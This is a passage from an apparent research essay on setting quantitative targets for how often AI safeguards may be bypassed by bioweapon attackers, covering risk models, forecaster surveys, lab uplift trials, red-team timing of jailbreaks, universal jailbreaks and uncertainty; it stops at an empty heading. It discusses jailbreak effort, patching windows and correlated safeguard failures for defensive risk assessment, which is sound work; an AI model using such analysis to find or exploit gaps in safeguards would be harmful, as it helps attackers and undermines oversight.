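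The greater severity of Righetti's virus-discovery scenario, which has a 1.3% chance of an epidemic and 52,000 expected deaths a year, also has little effect on a check at 10,000 deaths. Keeping the toll to 100 deaths a year requires a b* of 0.2% in this scenario instead of 0.83%, but b* on the criterion line only falls from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,500.

### A percentage of the baseline risk

A government might instead decide that AI may add at most 10% to the baseline risk. That would allow 200 extra deaths a year, so b* would be 200/12,000, or 1.7%. Counting epidemics gives the same answer, because in Righetti's central case AI multiplies both deaths and epidemics by seven. If *r* is the permitted increase and *m* is the multiple, the formula is:

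**b\* = r / (m − 1) = 0.1 / 6 = 1.7%, or 1 attacker in 60**

This formula does not include the attempt rate. If ten times as many people made attempts, both the baseline and the added risk would be ten times higher, and b* would stay at 1.7%. This is convenient when nobody knows how many attackers there are, but the permitted toll would also rise tenfold, from 200 deaths a year to 2,000, so the public would get less protection when the danger is greater. Absolute limits on added risk, which Koessler and colleagues prefer, avoid this problem.

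The multiple is uncertain too. The six specialists who reviewed Righetti's model gave median estimates of 0.2% a year for the chance of an epidemic without AI and 0.6% with it, a tripling that gives a b* of 5%. Their median estimates of expected deaths were 5,000 a year without AI and 7,000 with it, a 40% increase that gives a b* of 25%. The same six people's answers therefore lead to targets that differ by a factor of five. Medians for separate questions can come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other.

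### Why the answers differ

All these targets have the same denominator, the added risk, so they differ only in how much extra risk they permit. Multiplying each b* by 12,000 gives the expected deaths a year.

| Criterion | b* | Attackers who may get help | Extra deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of baseline risk | 1.7% | 1 in 60 | 200 |
| 100 deaths a year | 0.83% | 1 in 120 | 100 |
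| British anchor, slope −1, at 10,000 deaths | 0.011% | 1 in 9,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 death a year | 0.0083% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 |
| British anchor, slope −2, at 10,000 deaths | 0.000056% | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.007 |

Lines with slopes of −1 and −2 through the same anchor agree at 50 deaths and differ only through extrapolation, by a factor of 200 at 10,000 deaths. The judgement about Canvey Island provides no basis for choosing between them at the scale of an epidemic.

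The line with a slope of −1 is strict for a different reason. It limits a single industrial site, while an AI model may have users all over the world. Britain has about 1,400 major-hazard sites, and if each used its full allowance, their combined frequency would be 1,400 times the limit for one site. Giving that whole allowance to AI would raise b* from 1 in 9,000 to about 16%. This is too generous, since few chemical plants could kill 10,000 people, but it shows that b* depends heavily on whether a model is treated as one plant or as an industry.

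A fixed toll is the easiest of these criteria to defend, because the decision-maker has to say openly how many deaths are acceptable. Someone who considers an epidemic worse than the same number of scattered deaths can choose a lower toll and explain why.

### Extra attempts that safeguards don't prevent

The division T/Δ assumes that safeguards reduce all of the added risk in proportion to b. Some of it may not depend on b, because people whom AI encouraged to start may carry on without the model after the safeguards block them. Righetti's estimate includes such people, since it doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates and people without science degrees when AI is available.

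In the worst case, all of them would. The number of unaided attempts by these two groups would then double, while their chance of success would stay the same as without AI. On Righetti's central values, this would raise the baseline risk by about a quarter, or roughly 500 deaths a year. Even perfect safeguards could not then keep the extra toll below 100 deaths a year or below 10% of the baseline.

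In practice, many people would probably give up when the model refused to help, or never start if they knew it would refuse. But setting a target for b can't address attackers whom the model attracts and then refuses to help.

### What forecasters expected of safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the large survey that Righetti compared with his own results, also covered how much safeguards would help. Its respondents, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident.

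The median expert put this chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also made sure that model weights stayed private, models were protected against jailbreaks, and firms that make synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

AI thus added 0.95 percentage points, of which 0.1 remained after the precautions, or 10.5%. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4%, but the 1.5% is the forecast for a different condition, in which AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test. Using it here would wrongly put the remaining share at 8%. Rounding has a larger effect. If the 0.4% was rounded from a value between 0.35% and 0.45%, the remaining share is between 5% and 16%.

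That share reflects both the model's safeguards and DNA screening, so it is not a bypass probability. Screening would stop some attackers who had already got past the safeguards. It would also stop some who never used AI, which would reduce the baseline. If screening halved every risk, the chance of an epidemic would be 0.15% without AI and 0.625% with unrestricted AI. The safeguards would then have to fail against 53% of attackers to produce the experts' 0.4%. If screening had no effect, they would have to fail against 10.5%. The experts' answers are compatible with either figure.

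Even the lower figure is well above every target in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the precautions as bringing the risk close to its baseline, but a rise from 0.3% to 0.4% is an increase of a third, more than three times what a 10% limit would allow. With the survey's numbers, a 10% limit requires a b* of 3.2%. The 0.3% baseline also includes laboratory accidents. If these make up half of it and the limit covers only deliberate attacks, b* falls to 1.6%, almost the same as with Righetti's figures.

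The experts also expected less harm from a given amount of help than Righetti did. Their estimate of 0.95 points is close to his 0.9, but they were considering a model that let half of all non-experts make the virus, while his lets 11% of science graduates do so. They may have thought that other obstacles, such as finding a virus that spreads, would still stop most attackers. If they were right, Righetti's Δ is too high for the ability he describes, and the targets are too strict.

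### Whether current models provide this much help

Righetti's Δ applies only to a model that meets both of his conditions: a gain of 10 percentage points in the laboratory trial, and attack plans that the security experts judge satisfactory. Satisfactory means a score of at least 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

The largest public trial of this kind found no such effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind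 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, chance could have hidden a moderate benefit. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of AI, which excludes the 10 points in Righetti's condition. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, because combining them makes small effects easier to detect. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to a success rate of 6.6%, even the upper end would add only about 9 points.

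Some other results were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and completed one core task about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this progress into success. But attackers would have to find and equip their own laboratory, while the participants only had to choose from an inventory.

Hong and colleagues' trial was limited to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That matches Righetti's cut-off for counting someone as an attacker, but he expects most successes among unaided graduates to take a year or more. The trial therefore represents the typical attacker better than the most dangerous one.

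AI looks much more helpful for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with help from AI models. Written tests may therefore be a poor guide to Δ. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the test in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the median expert's answer would now put the risk at 1.5% a year. But the experts probably assumed that a model that did so well on the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory.

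Forecasters changed their risk estimates only slightly after learning the results of the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Of the 65 respondents who returned after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

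Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different outcome. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, the median risk would be 0.7% a year. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. A gain of 20 points in the laboratory would add about 0.4 points to the yearly risk, less than half of what Righetti derives from a gain of 10. This may be partly because he assumes a model without safeguards, while the respondents were forecasting real outbreaks and may have allowed for companies' safeguards. If so, dividing by their 0.4 points would count the safeguards twice and make b* too lenient.

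The respondents did not expect a large effect soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. There is little reason to be confident in these forecasts, because the respondents had overestimated AI in the laboratory and earlier forecasters had underestimated it on the virology test. No public trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with models from 2026.

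Developers publish some evidence about newer models in system cards, which report a model's tests. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who used AI models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. This is evidence that AI models help experts write plans, but Righetti's condition concerns graduates in a laboratory, so the result does not show that the model meets it.

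### Targets for less capable models

A model that falls short of Righetti's condition still adds some risk, which can be estimated from his factors. In a simple case, the 1.32-fold improvement from Hong and colleagues' trial applies to science graduates and people without science degrees, while biologists' success and everyone's willingness to try stay the same. The baseline risk then rises by 8%, or about 160 deaths a year.

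If a model instead helps only biologists and doubles their chance of success in the laboratory, as Righetti assumes for his more capable AI, the baseline risk rises by 74%, or about 1,500 deaths a year. Doubling biologists' success adds more risk than a small improvement among novices because most attackers who are capable without AI are biologists.

| Criterion | b* if novices improve 1.32-fold | b* if only biologists' success doubles | b* in Righetti's central case |
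| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of baseline risk | No limit | 13% | 1.7% |
| 100 deaths a year | 61% | 6.7% | 0.83% |
| British anchor, slope −1, at 10,000 deaths | 0.81% | 0.09% | 0.011% |
| 1 death a year | 0.61% | 0.067% | 0.0083% |

On the trial's best estimate, a model from mid-2025 would need no safeguards to keep the added risk within 10% of the baseline. That conclusion is fragile, because at the upper end of the credible interval, where AI makes novices 2.35 times as likely to succeed, the added risk would be 35% of the baseline and b* would be 29%. The estimate also leaves out any help the model might give with other weapons.

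The target can also tighten quickly. If a developer accepted 100 deaths a year and designed its safeguards around the mid-2025 trial, it could let 61% of attackers through. A later model that met Righetti's condition would require safeguards about 70 times better. Trials take months to run and longer to publish, while developers release new models several times a year. A developer that waits for a trial before tightening its target may therefore have already released the more capable model. It would be safer to derive b* from the most help the next model could plausibly give, and relax it if a trial shows the model gives less.

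## From red-team effort to a bypass probability

The bypass probability b depends on how long an attacker keeps trying. An attacker may have almost no chance of finding a jailbreak in an afternoon but be nearly certain to find one in a year. To compare its safeguards with a target, a developer therefore has to know how long they take to bypass and how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

Most safeguard tests don't measure how long a jailbreak takes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests whether AI agents assist with illegal plans, argues that a plain success rate doesn't reflect the effort an attack takes, and measures the time to the first jailbreak within a fixed budget. That is the right measure if one answer is enough to cause the harm. Building a weapon probably takes dozens of answers, so Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get a full set of answers.

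### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

In the hypothetical evaluation, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and a red team tries to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer times. This gives E(r), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting r requests answered.

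Several design choices make the red team faster than real attackers. Its members can start with the easiest requests, while an attacker needs the answers in a certain order. They also learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas an attacker might discover that an answer is wrong only when an experiment fails. The developer pays red-teamers for success, drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. If these choices make E(r) too short, the developer overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

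The developer tests some safeguards separately. Banning testers would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The test also has to account for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests in that time, but an attacker with laboratory work to do could use only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

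### From lost time to added deaths

To get the yearly risk, Clymer and colleagues multiply attempts and damage per success by the average chance of success, which depends on t, the time an attacker invests. Experts estimate how t varies among attackers, and draw one curve for the chance of success with no model and another for the chance with unrestricted help. The curve for a safeguarded model follows from the second of these:

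**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)**

Q is the number of requests an attacker can use per day, so r requests take r/Q productive days. Suppose an attacker makes 60 requests at two a day, which takes 30 days, and loses another 45 days to the safeguards. After 75 days, this attacker has the same chance of success as someone with unrestricted help has after 30. The safeguards shift each point on the curve to the right by the amount of time the attacker loses to them.

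We can calculate a bypass probability this way using the same invented values as before, ten attackers a year and 1,000 deaths per success. Suppose that an attacker's chance of success rises by 0.25 percentage points a month without a model and by 0.5 points with unrestricted help. Suppose also that finding a universal jailbreak takes two months, during which the attacker makes no progress, and that it then gives the attacker unrestricted help.

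| Time the attacker spends | Share of attackers | Success with no model | Success with unrestricted help | Success with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5 months | 30% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 months | 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Average | | 1% | 2% | 1.25% |

The expected toll is 100 deaths a year with no model, 200 with unrestricted help and 125 with safeguards. The model thus adds 25 deaths out of a possible 100, and the effective bypass probability is 25%:

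**effective b = (risk with safeguards − risk with no model) / (risk with unrestricted help − risk with no model)**

This is the number to compare with b*. It is lower than the share of attackers who find a jailbreak (50% here), because those attackers lose two months finding it.

The example also confirms the misprint in Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk with no model. If that formula used the curve for unrestricted help, the model would contribute 125 − 200 = −75 deaths a year, and any model whose safeguards slowed attackers down would appear to save lives.

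A less obvious problem is that the equations count attackers' wasted time as a benefit of safeguards. In the table, people who stop after a month spend all of it looking for a jailbreak, and are less likely to succeed than if the model did not exist. A cautious analyst would assume that they turn to textbooks instead and keep their 0.25% chance of success. That assumption raises the effective b from 25% to 37.5%.

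The gap matters more if a jailbreak takes three months to find. People who spend ten months would then succeed 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. The equations still give an effective b of exactly zero, which makes the model seem harmless, but only because the others do worse and offset this rise in the average. On the cautious assumption, the effective b is 20%.

With the same caution, b is 10% if a jailbreak takes four months to find, 1% if it takes 4.9 months and zero if it takes five. A tenfold stricter target seems to require only 27 more days of resistance because nobody in the example persists for more than ten months. If one attacker in a hundred kept going for 20 months instead of ten, safeguards that take 4.9 months to jailbreak would allow 3.5 extra deaths a year rather than one. When a target is strict, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the most persistent attackers, and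 there is the least evidence about them.

Averaging the red team's times can also understate risk. Suppose a jailbreak is equally likely to take one month or nine. b is 62.5% if the search takes one month and zero if it takes nine, so the average is 31%. Using the average time of five months would instead give an effective b of zero. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random quantity, but their equation does not show how to average over it. An analyst should calculate the risk for each possible time first and then average the risks.

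### Which way the six assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations. They acknowledge that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A few answers are enough for a quick attack | Too low |
| 2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | The model, or news of a jailbreak, attracts more people | Too low |
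| 3. Attempts are independent | Many attackers use the same jailbreak | Right on average, but the worst years are too mild |
| 4. AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI makes attacks deadlier, or encourages people to persist | Too low |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They look up the blocked answers elsewhere, or they give up | Too low if they look elsewhere, too high if they give up |
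| 6. Attackers use a fixed number of answers a day | They collect many answers while a jailbreak works | Too low |

Most of the likely errors make the estimate too low, so the developer has to compensate with pessimistic inputs, such as a strong red team and a high attempt rate.

The fourth assumption still allows the curve for unrestricted help to rise higher than unaided attackers could ever reach, however long they work. But the equations use the same number of attempts, deaths per success and distribution of time with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) directly estimates how many times likelier an attack is to succeed with AI, without using time as an intermediate step. In all but two of its cyberattack scenarios, current AI made success more likely.

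For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues advise setting the number of useful requests a day at an upper bound, to be on the safe side. This works in the patching test, because a tester gets more answers before each patch. In the equation, however, a higher number makes the safeguards look stronger, unless one jailbreak works for every request. Suppose evading the safeguards takes half a day per request. The safeguards then add one day to the attacker's work if a day's progress takes two requests, but two days if it takes four.

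The risk estimate then becomes one step in a developer's structured argument, or safety case. Developers must show that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices in the way they tested, that their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Expert judgement is the evidence for many of these claims, including the claim that the six assumptions are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that developers will end up "crying wolf" if they make every input pessimistic.

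### When one jailbreak serves everyone

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one fault disables several protections at once. A universal jailbreak is a failure of this kind because it removes the same protection against every attacker who learns of it.

With 1,000 attackers a year, one a year gets help on average, whether each has a separate 0.1% chance of getting it or there is a 0.1% chance a year of a universal jailbreak that helps them all. If help raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point and a success kills 1,000 people, the model adds ten expected deaths a year in both cases, but the chance of a very bad year differs.

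| Extra deaths in a year, n or more | Chance if attackers have separate chances | Chance if they share a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,800 |

Separate chances lead to one extra mass killing about every 100 years, while a shared jailbreak leads to about ten in the same year, once every 1,000 years. The Dutch national criterion adds three standard deviations to the expected toll. The resulting score is 310 for the separate chances and about 1,000 for the shared jailbreak.

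This comparison adds up all the deaths in a year. A regulator who plotted each attack as its own event would get the same F-N curve in both cases, with 0.01 attacks a year that each kill 1,000 people. It seems more sensible to count attacks that depend on the same jailbreak as one event, since a single failure caused them all and one patch might have stopped them.

Shared jailbreaks matter much less when serious attempts are rarer than one a year, because there is seldom a second attacker to share with. If there is one attempt every two years on average, two or more occur in only 9% of years. With one a decade, this happens in about one year in 200. Righetti's central values imply about five attempts a year with AI, but nearly all would fail even with the model's help. Attackers who could succeed appear only once every 18 years, and two would appear in the same year about once in 640 years.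 For epidemics, a decision-maker can therefore mostly ignore sharing and work with expected deaths.

That stops being true if attackers come in waves, or if news of a working jailbreak prompts people to try. It is also wrong for cyberattacks, where thousands of criminals are active at any time. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help cyberattackers, and it takes sharing into account. The scale adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. On the last of these, a technique gets zero if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and the maximum score if it is public. Because each level of the scale is meant to be several times worse than the one below, adding the scores is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, as the basic equation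 does.

Failures can also be shared between safeguards rather than between attackers, and this does raise the expected toll. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each fail against 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, 1% of attackers get past both, but if the same attackers defeat both, 10% do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion. If they always failed together, they would fail one time in ten, which is ten times as often as a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

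*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured such overlap among defences built around the same model and found that they share failures. Differences in how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the undefended model accounted for 71% of the association. The remainder was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same attack. The defences may therefore share few weaknesses of their own, but a developer still can't multiply their failure rates, because some requests are easier to get past all of them.

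### How long a jailbreak may stay open

If safeguards hold except while a universal jailbreak is available, the effective b is the share of the year during which the jailbreak works, so b* limits that time. In the invented example, ten attackers a year work for four months each on average, so about 3.3 are active at any moment. A month of unrestricted help adds 0.25 percentage points to each one's chance of success. A month with a working jailbreak therefore adds 3.3 × 0.0025 × 1,000, or about 8.3 deaths, a twelfth of the 100 that a whole year would add.

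On Righetti's figures, tolerating 100 deaths a year gave a b* of about 0.8%, or about three days a year. Tolerating one death a year would allow 44 minutes. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year.

The three-day limit assumes that help is worth the same on every day of an attempt. The limit is too strict if attackers need guidance for weeks, and far too lenient if they can get all the help they need in one day. In the one-day case, if every attempt lasts three months and a jailbreak works for three days, everyone active during those days benefits fully. That is about 25% of the year's attackers, so b is 25% instead of 0.8%. Anthropic thinks that people with months to spend benefit far more from sustained help than from a single conversation, but says it cannot be confident about this.

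Clymer and colleagues appear to allow much more time. They simulate many deployments in which attackers start at random moments and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to exceed the threshold. They give the developer one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, and conclude that this is fast enough.

The simulation gives a longer time partly because it records harm when attacks succeed, not when attackers get help. An attack that succeeds a week after the jailbreak appears has had only a week of unrestricted help, so the rate rises slowly at first. In the invented example, attacks succeeding one month after the jailbreak would add deaths at a rate of 25 a year, and those succeeding after three months at a rate of 50. A threshold of 50 deaths a year would thus reproduce the three-month delay. With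 a threshold of one death a year, the delay would be about a day. The three months in the paper also come from example parameters and do not describe any real model. (The published pseudo-code appears to count an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice. If the program did the same, the true delay would be longer.)

Closing the jailbreak also doesn't undo the help attackers have already received. If the developer in the invented example restricted access after one month, the rate of extra deaths would never go far above 25 a year, so a monitor with a threshold of 50 would show no breach. But attackers who got help during that month would keep their progress, and some would succeed over the following nine months. The total would still be 8.3 deaths, more than eight years' worth at the tolerable rate of one a year.

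A limit on response time is therefore incomplete without a limit on how often jailbreaks appear. On Righetti's figures, a developer can keep within 100 deaths a year if universal jailbreaks are available for an average of no more than three days a year. That gives the developer a month to respond to each jailbreak if one appears every ten years, three days if one appears every year, and about six hours if one appears every month.

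Companies can switch a model off much faster than that, but they may be reluctant to do so. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, but it objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5 without being jailbroken themselves. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that also blocks harmless requests more often.

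The case shows that withdrawal is possible, but gives little evidence of how long a serious jailbreak would remain usable. Exposure begins when attackers can first use a jailbreak, which may be before the developer learns of it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It aims to make such jailbreaks expensive to produce and to shut them down quickly, and has promised to monitor the channels for reporting them around the clock. Higher costs make jailbreaks rarer and faster detection shortens them. Halving their frequency reduces average harm as much as halving their duration.

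Safeguards can also be missing for only some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The three-day limit applies only to gaps that every attacker can use, so it does not apply here, although eleven months is more than a hundred times as long. If contractors made up one in 10,000 potential attackers and were no more likely than the rest to attack, the gap would add less than 0.01 percentage points to b. Even if the model's other safeguards did nothing, about one attacker in 110 would have to be a contractor for the gap to use up a b* of 0.8% over those months.

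## What uncertainty about attacker numbers does to the target

A developer could measure the bypass probability b perfectly and still not know whether its safeguards were good enough, because the target b* depends on how many attackers there are. For an AI model that gives unrestricted help, Righetti estimated between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year, with 90% credibility. If a government tolerates 100 extra deaths a year, safeguards can fail against at most about 8% of attackers at the low end of that interval and about 0.03% at the high end. (These percentages count every death as added by the AI model. The baseline is only about a seventh of the total in his central case, so the error is small.) The six specialists who reviewed his risk model were even less certain. Their median lower and upper bounds were 500 and 550,000 deaths, which would give b* values of 20% and 0.02%.

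### How errors combine

Uncertainty grows as the calculation goes on, as Righetti noticed in his reviewers' answers. Their typical interval covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people who could succeed, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

To see how the errors combine, divide the top of a factor's 90% interval by the bottom and call the result its spread, S. An interval from 10 to 40 has a spread of 4. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, their variances add too. If each factor has a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product follows from:

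**(log S)² = (log S₁)² + (log S₂)² + ...**

Squaring gives the widest factor most of the influence. Multiplying a factor with a spread of 100 by one with a spread of 4 gives a product with a spread of about 120, so the narrower factor adds little. Two factors with spreads of 100 give a product with a spread of about 670.

The table roughly divides up the uncertainty in this way for science graduates, using Righetti's printed intervals for the case without AI. Righetti does not make this calculation himself.

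| Factor | 90% interval | Spread | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20,000 to 1 million | 50 | 24% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 10% to 70% | 7 | 6% |
| Rate of trying, per million people a year | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | 33% |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 33% |

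The combined spread is about 2,900. Knowing exactly how many attackers overcome the practical obstacles would reduce it only to about 2,300, while knowing the exact rate of trying would reduce it to about 660. Even narrowing the spread in the rate of trying from 100 to 10 would bring the total down to about 990. A third of the uncertainty comes from the rate of trying, and another third from the severity of epidemics, which AI developers can do little to study.

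Righetti attributes the width of his baseline intervals to the rate of trying among biologists and the small chance of a very severe epidemic, but does not say how much each contributes. When he raised only science graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 10%, the median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year, and it stayed below 33,000 when he raised only their rate of trying, from 0.03 to 1 per million. Raising both took it above 100,000. He concludes that an analyst who overlooks such interactions could greatly underestimate the risk.

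His remark about biologists applies to the baseline, where they make up about three-quarters of capable attackers. The target depends on the added risk Δ, and most of that comes from science graduates whom AI makes capable. On his central values, raising the biologists' rate of trying 100-fold, from the bottom of his interval to the top, multiplies the number of extra capable attackers by only 2.4. Someone who wants a better estimate of b* should therefore study graduates' motives first.

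The overall interval may also be too narrow. With AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic has a 90% interval of 0.15% to 12.75%, a spread of 85, and the death toll has a spread of 100. By the formula, expected deaths should then have a spread of about 600, but the printed interval has a spread of only about 250. Perhaps the simulation cut off the largest epidemics. Errors may also be shared between groups. If police records miss most plots, they probably miss them for biologists and graduates alike. A simulation that draws each group's rate separately lets these errors cancel when they would actually occur together. In the extreme case, where the same mistake causes the error in two factors with spreads of 100, the product has a spread of 10,000 instead of the 670 it would have if the errors were independent.

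For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one type of attack, discussed their answers and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage) than about chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% but a quantity has no such limit. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could do, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most.

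The same researchers tried replacing the experts with language models playing experts. The models' probability estimates were similar to the experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and their stated uncertainty was smaller. A developer who used the models to estimate the number of attackers would get a narrower interval and a more lenient target without having learned anything new about attackers.

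### Why the mean is higher than the median

Expected deaths are a mean, which can be several times higher than the median. In the invented example, each yearly attempt adds ten deaths if the attacker has unrestricted help, and the decision-maker tolerates one extra death a year. Suppose that one, ten or a hundred attempts a year are equally likely. The corresponding targets are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. With the 1% target, the toll would be 0.1, 1 or 10 deaths a year, so the expected toll is 3.7. To keep the expected toll at one, the analyst has to divide the tolerated toll, T, by the mean added risk of 370 deaths, which gives a target, b*, of 0.27%.

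Averaging the three targets gives 3.7%, which leads to an expected toll of nearly 14 deaths a year. This average is too lenient because the 10% target contributes most to it, even though that target comes from the lowest attacker count. A committee that averaged its members' targets would make this mistake.

One of Righetti's tables shows both effects. His estimate from extreme beliefs has a median of 0.1 attempts a year among Americans but a mean of 0.46, almost five times the median. The mean wait for one attempt is 47 years. Converting that wait into a rate gives about 0.02 attempts a year, less than a twentieth of the mean rate.

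His headline tolls are medians too, as the caption of his summary chart confirms. He does not report their means, but the interval is enough for an estimate. For a lognormal distribution:

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(S) / 3.29**

The upper end of the interval, 305,000, is 254 times the lower end, 1,200, which gives a σ of 1.68 and a mean 4.1 times the median. With his median of 14,000, the mean is 58,000 deaths a year. A lognormal curve fitted to the two ends of the interval has a median of 19,000 and a mean of 79,000. A target for expected deaths should therefore be four to six times stricter than one based on his median. The table shows the results for a tolerable toll of 100 deaths a year.

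| Point in the distribution | Deaths a year with AI | b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| Median | 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Mean, estimated | 58,000 to 79,000 | 0.13% to 0.17% |
| 95th percentile | 305,000 | 0.03% |

The last row suits a decision-maker who wants to be 95% sure that the toll stays under 100 deaths a year. This is stricter than requiring an average of 100, and a regulator should specify which it means.

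The mean also has a weakness, because about half of it comes from the part of the curve above 305,000 deaths a year, which Righetti gave only a 5% chance. He specified where that part begins but not its shape. If nothing above 305,000 were possible, the mean of the fitted curve would fall from 79,000 to about 40,000, and b* would nearly double to 0.25%.

He warned his reviewers about this with the example of an epidemic that had a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. He put the average at 1.4 million deaths, with two-thirds from the worst case. His probabilities actually give 1.05 million, with 96% from the worst case, so the example supports his point more strongly than he claimed. A narrow lognormal curve that missed the worst case would understate the average, while a very wide one would include disasters that nobody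 had argued for. He advised reviewers to set a maximum if necessary and to check whether they believed the worst case that their curve implied.

A toll of 305,000 a year means that lone attackers with AI help start an average-sized epidemic about every eight years. Someone who finds that rate unbelievable should cut the curve off below that point and explain why. Using the median instead has a similar effect on the target but doesn't make that judgement explicit.

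### Attackers who respond to safeguards

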